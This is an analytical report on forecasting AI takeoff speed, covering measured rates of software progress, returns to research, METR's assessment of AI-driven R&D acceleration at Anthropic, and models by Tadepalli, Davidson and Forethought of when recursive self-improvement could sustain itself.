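Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information had reported. In those projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under the model, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay for these tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them falls after the slowdown.

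The delays would be longer if k falls at high compute, and there are some signs of this in the data. In a version of the model that allows for it, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven.

The evidence for the model is limited. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, as the model predicts, but research staff grew too, so the trends don't reveal which input mattered. The roughly constant k within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families also fits the model, but the researchers note that other models of progress could predict the same thing.

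They also added human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Their calculation appears to give labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, but swapping the weights changes the result by only a few percentage points. We can infer little about an explosion from the small difference between 45 and 50 per cent, because the workforce would then grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year.

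## Has AI help already changed the rate that models take as their baseline?

The staff figures in that forecast include only people, but AI systems now do part of the research at leading companies. Takeoff models usually start from a rate of software progress that human researchers achieved, then multiply it by the speed-up from AI. A rate measured recently may already include some of that speed-up, in which case the model counts that part twice.

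Suppose people alone improve software threefold a year and today's AI systems double their pace. An analyst measures the result and mistakes it for the human rate:

| Case | Log points a year | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.10 | 3× |
| People with AI help | 2.20 | 9× |
| The measured rate, doubled again for AI help | 4.39 | 81× |

The same mistake inflates r, the returns to software research. Dividing 2.20 by the usual 0.86 log points of growth in research labour gives 2.6 instead of 1.28, because the 0.86 leaves out AI's work. If AI help had multiplied effective labour fourfold during the year, labour would have grown by 2.25 log points, and dividing 2.20 by 2.25 would give an r of about 1.

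AI help probably contributed little to rates measured before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that the figure still implies researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

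### Reasoning models came first

Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising faster after April 2024, too early for AI help to be the likely cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight possible curves to the early part of that index and of three other capability measures, then compared the curves' predictions with later results.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

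The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If AI help had sped up research in all areas, some of the benefit should have appeared there. But the record includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a modest change could be hard to detect.

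The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where reasoning training helps most. Reasoning training therefore explains the 2024 acceleration better than AI help does.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on a more recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys.

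They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed the uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but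 METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

The assessment only partly separates software from compute. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which leaves software as the main source of the acceleration. But the benchmark index combines the effects of both, and the public report gives no separate rate of software progress. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

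The baseline may also be too low, which METR lists as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so about 11 of the 19 baseline months came before it. If reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, their ordinary pace would be 1.4 to 1.6 times the baseline average, even without AI help. This is a rough upper estimate, because the one-off jump that came with reasoning models would raise that average.

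A jump could also make the new trend look steeper than it is. dprkay's *Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026. After the jump, the slope is 1.63 times as steep as before, which is still a considerable acceleration and falls within METR's interval. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may have used an unusually large amount of compute, in which case its lead over the old trend could be temporary. METR, which had the compute records, rejected faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration.

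### How much faster are the researchers?

If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress has to speed up by a larger factor than effective compute growth does. Suppose software had been improving threefold a year and training compute growing 4.5-fold. Effective compute then grew by 1.10 + 1.50 = 2.60 log points a year. Doubling this to 5.21 with compute growth unchanged requires 3.70 log points a year from software, which is 3.4 times the old pace, or a 40-fold gain a year.

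Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same argument with a slightly smaller figure of 2.5 to 3. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her next step is to work out how much AI must have sped up the researchers themselves:

1. She widens the software acceleration to between two and three times, to allow for doubt about its size and how much of it AI caused.
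2. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive.
3. She raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Research inputs have to keep growing faster to sustain the new pace, while hiring continues at roughly its old rate.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate. She expects the acceleration to compound as models improve, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

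In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave a figure similar to Cotra's, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This doesn't confirm Cotra's estimate, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff had also reported only half that gain with an earlier model a few months before, so much of the year's progress came before the twelvefold figure could apply.

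Her calculation also assumes that compute for experiments didn't speed up along with labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this compute, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by 0.55 gives 44 per cent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

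His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run many more experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. AI help may have caused Anthropic to buy the extra experiments, so they belong in a forecast where companies can keep buying chips, but not in a forecast of a software intelligence explosion, where they would not be available.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

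Anthropic has its own reason to measure the effect of AI help, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks as its models improve, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

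In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests.

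Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR later reviewed public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

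At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. After METR's report, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

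Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used an average that runs to October 2025. The acceleration by Anthropic's definition is smaller than 1.9 if progress was faster during part of that period, and larger if AI help had already raised the average in 2025. Tadepalli's correction also matters, because the policy excludes acceleration from other inputs.

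### Does a faster rate mean the loop can sustain itself?

In September, two months before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps researchers, but he doubts that better AI speeds up research enough to overcome diminishing returns, which is the same condition that the threshold of r = 1 marks.

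Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Without human help, its models completed 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the year so far. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer. Naam acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks, but a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of research ability.

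Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously. METR found a similar pattern in its interviews, with most of the acceleration coming from AI assistance. Naam's evidence is compatible with a doubled rate of progress, because models that need frequent correction can still save researchers a lot of time. It is a stronger objection to assuming that the next doubling will follow soon, since that may require AI to complete long projects alone.

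A shortage of training compute or experiment compute could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these two bottlenecks in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR saw no sign that either would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its staff changed their view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and are not confident in the result. They were also studying a company that could still expand its compute.

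A shortage of compute may not be the only limit. In a July report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Cotra's tenfold speed-up therefore isn't directly equivalent to having ten times as many AI researchers.

### Choosing a starting rate

A modeller who starts from a pre-2024 rate can add the full effect of AI help without counting it twice. But that rate excludes later improvements such as reasoning training, which human researchers might have continued without much AI help. A recent rate includes those improvements, but the modeller has to remove AI's contribution or add only the help that comes after the measurement.

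The next table uses the earlier example, with threefold software progress and 4.5-fold compute growth before the acceleration. It applies METR's 80 per cent share to METR's central estimate and the two alternatives METR considers plausible.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Software gain a year now | Software gain without AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 6.6× | 3.5× |
| 2× | 40× | 5× |
| 3× | 550× | 8.5× |

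The rates in the last column vary much less, but they depend on the 80 per cent share. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure in the middle row would be 11-fold, including any gain from extra experiments. The threefold starting rate is also uncertain.

A rate from 2024 is a sensible baseline for a model that begins in that year, such as the AI Futures Model, because the rate predates most of the AI help. Modelers who start in late 2026 could use the 40-fold rate, but they would have to treat the AI help available then as already included in it and count that help as a research input when estimating r.

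## How much does projected takeoff speed depend on the assumed rate?

A faster starting rate of software progress shortens a projected takeoff, but how much depends on how the modeller sets r, the returns to software research. If the modeller sets r independently of the rate, a faster rate only makes the same events happen sooner. If the modeller calculates r from the rate, a faster rate can also change the projection from fading progress to accelerating progress.

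### Ten doublings of software efficiency

A simple step model shows the difference. It is original arithmetic for illustration, not a published forecast. Suppose AI takes over all software research while compute stays fixed, and software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. Eightfold is the median speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought. Research inputs had been growing by 0.86 log points a year, researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ is 1), and software has no ceiling. The calculation has three steps:

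1. Divide the old doubling time by eight to get the time for the first doubling.
2. Divide the old rate of software growth by 0.86 to get r, or hold r at 1.28.
3. Multiply the time for each doubling by 2^(1/r − 1) to get the time for the next.

If software efficiency had been tripling every year, it had been doubling every 7.6 months. The first doubling in the projected takeoff then takes an eighth as long, or 0.95 months. With r at 1.28, each doubling takes 86 per cent as long as the one before. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

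| Past software gain a year | r from the rate | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings, r from the rate | Ten doublings, r held at 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | 0.93 | 2 months | 16 months | 7.2 months |
| 3× | 1.28 | 7 days | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 10× | 2.68 | 7 hours | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |

The "Tenth doubling" column uses the r calculated from the rate.

If r is held fixed, the total time for the ten doublings is inversely proportional to the rate in log points. Tenfold a year is 2.9 times as fast as 2.23-fold a year in those units, so it shortens the total time by a factor of 2.9. The factor is 13 if r is calculated from the rate.

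If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.23-fold a year, r is just below 1 and each doubling takes 5 per cent longer than the last. Software still improves a thousandfold in 16 months, because the initial speed-up wears off slowly. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the model projects that the tenth doubling takes seven hours, which is hard to believe if anyone has to run an experiment or train a new model in that time.

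The step model is also more sensitive to r than Forethought's simulation. Forethought multiplies the time for each doubling by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles. The step model sets p to 1. Forethought's median is 0.3, because researchers duplicate one another's work and a fixed supply of compute limits what extra labour can do. If p is 0.3 and r still comes from the rate, the ten doublings take 14, 7.8 and 2.7 months. The gap between the slowest and fastest cases shrinks from 13-fold to about fivefold.

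### Efficiency and capability must both improve

The step model starts with AI doing all the research. Tadepalli studies research that is only partly automated and works out when it can keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers.

He separates two kinds of progress that the usual research equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Combining them implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers, which he finds implausible.

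The tasks that only people can do limit the benefit of cheap AI labour. Even with unlimited AI labour on the other tasks, research output can't exceed:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises the limit to about six times what people could do alone, and automating 90 per cent raises it to about 370 times.

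If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, research output approaches a limit, and progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks, and progress also slows.

Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

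capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

The smaller ratio decides the outcome, so very fast progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency.

The efficiency ratio is again r, but applied to inference, which determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a single task, so better work at the same cost also counts as an efficiency gain.

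### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Data on inference efficiency are scarce, so Tadepalli averages one inference estimate with three estimates of training efficiency.

| Estimate | Log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining of language models (Ho and colleagues) | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 1/6 |
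| Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | |

The average efficiency gain is equivalent to 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed to keep the loop going. No existing measurement can distinguish a gain of 2.5-fold a year from one of 2.3-fold, but at the lower rate the central estimate would no longer imply an explosion.

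He estimates capability from METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

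The estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on only the 15 of 96 tasks that took people more than four hours. Using all the tasks longer than one hour would lower it to about 1.4, which is still enough.

The condition depends on how fast the time horizon grows, not on its current length. In the OpenAI records that Naam cites, success on real research tasks in July was about the same as the year-to-date average. If progress on real research is that much slower than on METR's tasks, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

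### An explosion in 49 per cent of draws

Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random 200,000 times and checked both conditions each time.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for most of the uncertainty that he could trace to particular inputs. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24 per cent, and the rest depends on how the rate combines with them. Of those five, growth in research inputs accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and none of the others accounts for more than 2 per cent.

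Essentially none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Based on the assumed distribution, the slowest fifth has rates below about 1.9-fold a year and the fastest fifth has rates above about 3.6-fold. Published estimates of software progress fall both below the lower cutoff and above the upper one, so the choice of study can nearly determine the result.

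The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws that end in an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development, and he thinks it can't support a precise probability even if the model is right.

The distribution for the efficiency rate is also narrower than the spread of estimates across studies, because he sets its width by averaging the uncertainty that each study reports and leaves out the differences between their central estimates. Its 95 per cent range is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The lowest of his own four estimates, 0.09 log points, is almost six standard deviations below the middle, so the simulation almost never draws it. Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for all software progress is higher than about 99 per cent of draws. With a wider distribution,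 the efficiency rate would probably account for more of the uncertainty.

Dropping the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the other three raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. The efficiency condition would then hold in roughly 70 per cent of draws instead of 56. There is a case for dropping that estimate, since it covers only the innovations that Gundlach's team tested and appears to leave out gains from better data. But it is the only one of the four that excludes gains from larger training runs, and those gains would not be available during an explosion.

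### What the 49 per cent leaves out

Tadepalli's result does not show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop an explosion. He does account for experiment compute in the past growth of research inputs, which puts the top of his range at 1.15 log points a year. At that growth rate, the central efficiency returns fall to 0.80.

The model omits other factors that could make an explosion more likely. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks.

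The model also counts even very slow accelerations as explosions. With returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for returns of 2. Many of the draws that count as explosions are close to the threshold, so the 49 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often takeoff would be fast.

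### What matters more in Davidson's model

Forecasts of takeoff speed depend on more than whether the loop sustains itself, and in some of them the software rate is not the main source of uncertainty. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model by moving one parameter at a time from a cautious value to an aggressive one. He ranked the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed:

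1. The compute needed to train AGI
2. The gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them
3. The loss from doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research

Davidson calculated the fourth parameter, software returns, from a past rate of progress, so the assumed rate affects projected takeoff speed through that parameter. The fifth parameter is how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

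Lowering the median requirement for AGI from about 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP reduces the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1. A lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap between partial and full automation. It also means that takeoff begins while the largest training runs still use a small share of the world's AI chips, so developers can scale them up quickly by using a larger share.

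A simpler version of the calculation, which leaves out AI's help in research, allows a rough comparison between the effects of the gap's size and the software rate. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, while crossing a gap of two takes two or three. If software had been doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years, the same growth in research spending would imply returns of about 3.1 instead of 1.25. Software would then grow by 0.78 log points a year after investment picks up, instead of 0.31. By this arithmetic, crossing four orders of magnitude would take about five years, so the faster rate shortens the crossing less than halving the gap does.

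### Speed-up and returns in Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts with AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It draws the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to software's limits at random, but every run assumes that software had been doubling every three months, or improving 16-fold a year.

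That baseline is much faster than most measured rates because it counts a different quantity. It starts from a six-month doubling time for training efficiency, including post-training, and halves it to three months because more efficient training also makes AI workers more capable. The estimate of r was doubled for the same reason.

The next table shows how the result of their formula changes with each parameter. These are new calculations that ignore the ceiling and vary one parameter at a time, keeping the others at their medians. With all parameters at their medians, ten doublings take 3.2 months. Forethought doesn't vary the past rate, so that row uses Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year.

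| Parameter | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2× to 32× | 12.9 to 0.8 months |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 22 to 2.1 months |
| Past software gain a year | 2× to 50× | 12.9 to 2.3 months |
| Effect of extra labour on the pace, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 3.5 to 2.8 months |

The initial speed-up and r both affect projected takeoff speed more than the past rate does, even when the rate varies over a very wide range. But the table holds r fixed when the rate changes. If the modeller also recalculated r, the rate would have a larger effect, as in the step model.

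The initial speed-up is hard to estimate because no company has had 900 times its usual research labour. Five researchers surveyed about this case expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Forethought converted their average answer into a tenfold speed-up for software, and got a 15-fold speed-up from a simple economic model. It chose a lower median estimate, eightfold, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

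Across the full simulation, 57 per cent of runs fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and 18 per cent fit at least ten. These figures depend less on the past rate than the calendar times do, because they measure progress in years at the old pace. If r is 1 and research becomes eight times as fast, software makes eight years of progress in one year, whether it had been doubling every three months or every six.

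How long an acceleration can last depends mainly on how far software is from its limits. In another version, AI's contribution builds up over five years, and the share of runs with at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Forethought thinks this is because that version starts further from the limits and uses a higher r, with a median of 1.7.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

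Published tests of the AI Futures Model also suggest that parameters other than the starting rate matter most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests a simplified version of the model by varying one parameter at a time and drawing the others at random. The date when AI does 99 per cent of AI research depends most on how quickly software research gets harder and how quickly AI automates it. The other parameters have modest effects.

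This test measures a date, so it doesn't show which parameters most affect the speed of takeoff after that date. A measured rate of software progress could also affect takeoff speed indirectly, because faster past progress for the same growth in research inputs implies that research is getting harder more slowly.

In the full model, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI has automated all the research, its taste has to improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With one forecaster's median parameters, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling of AI's boost to research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38 per cent of that forecaster's simulations, the doublings get faster.

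Projected takeoff speed depends partly on how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a typical researcher does, and on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Measuring how fast the compute needed for training falls can't establish either.
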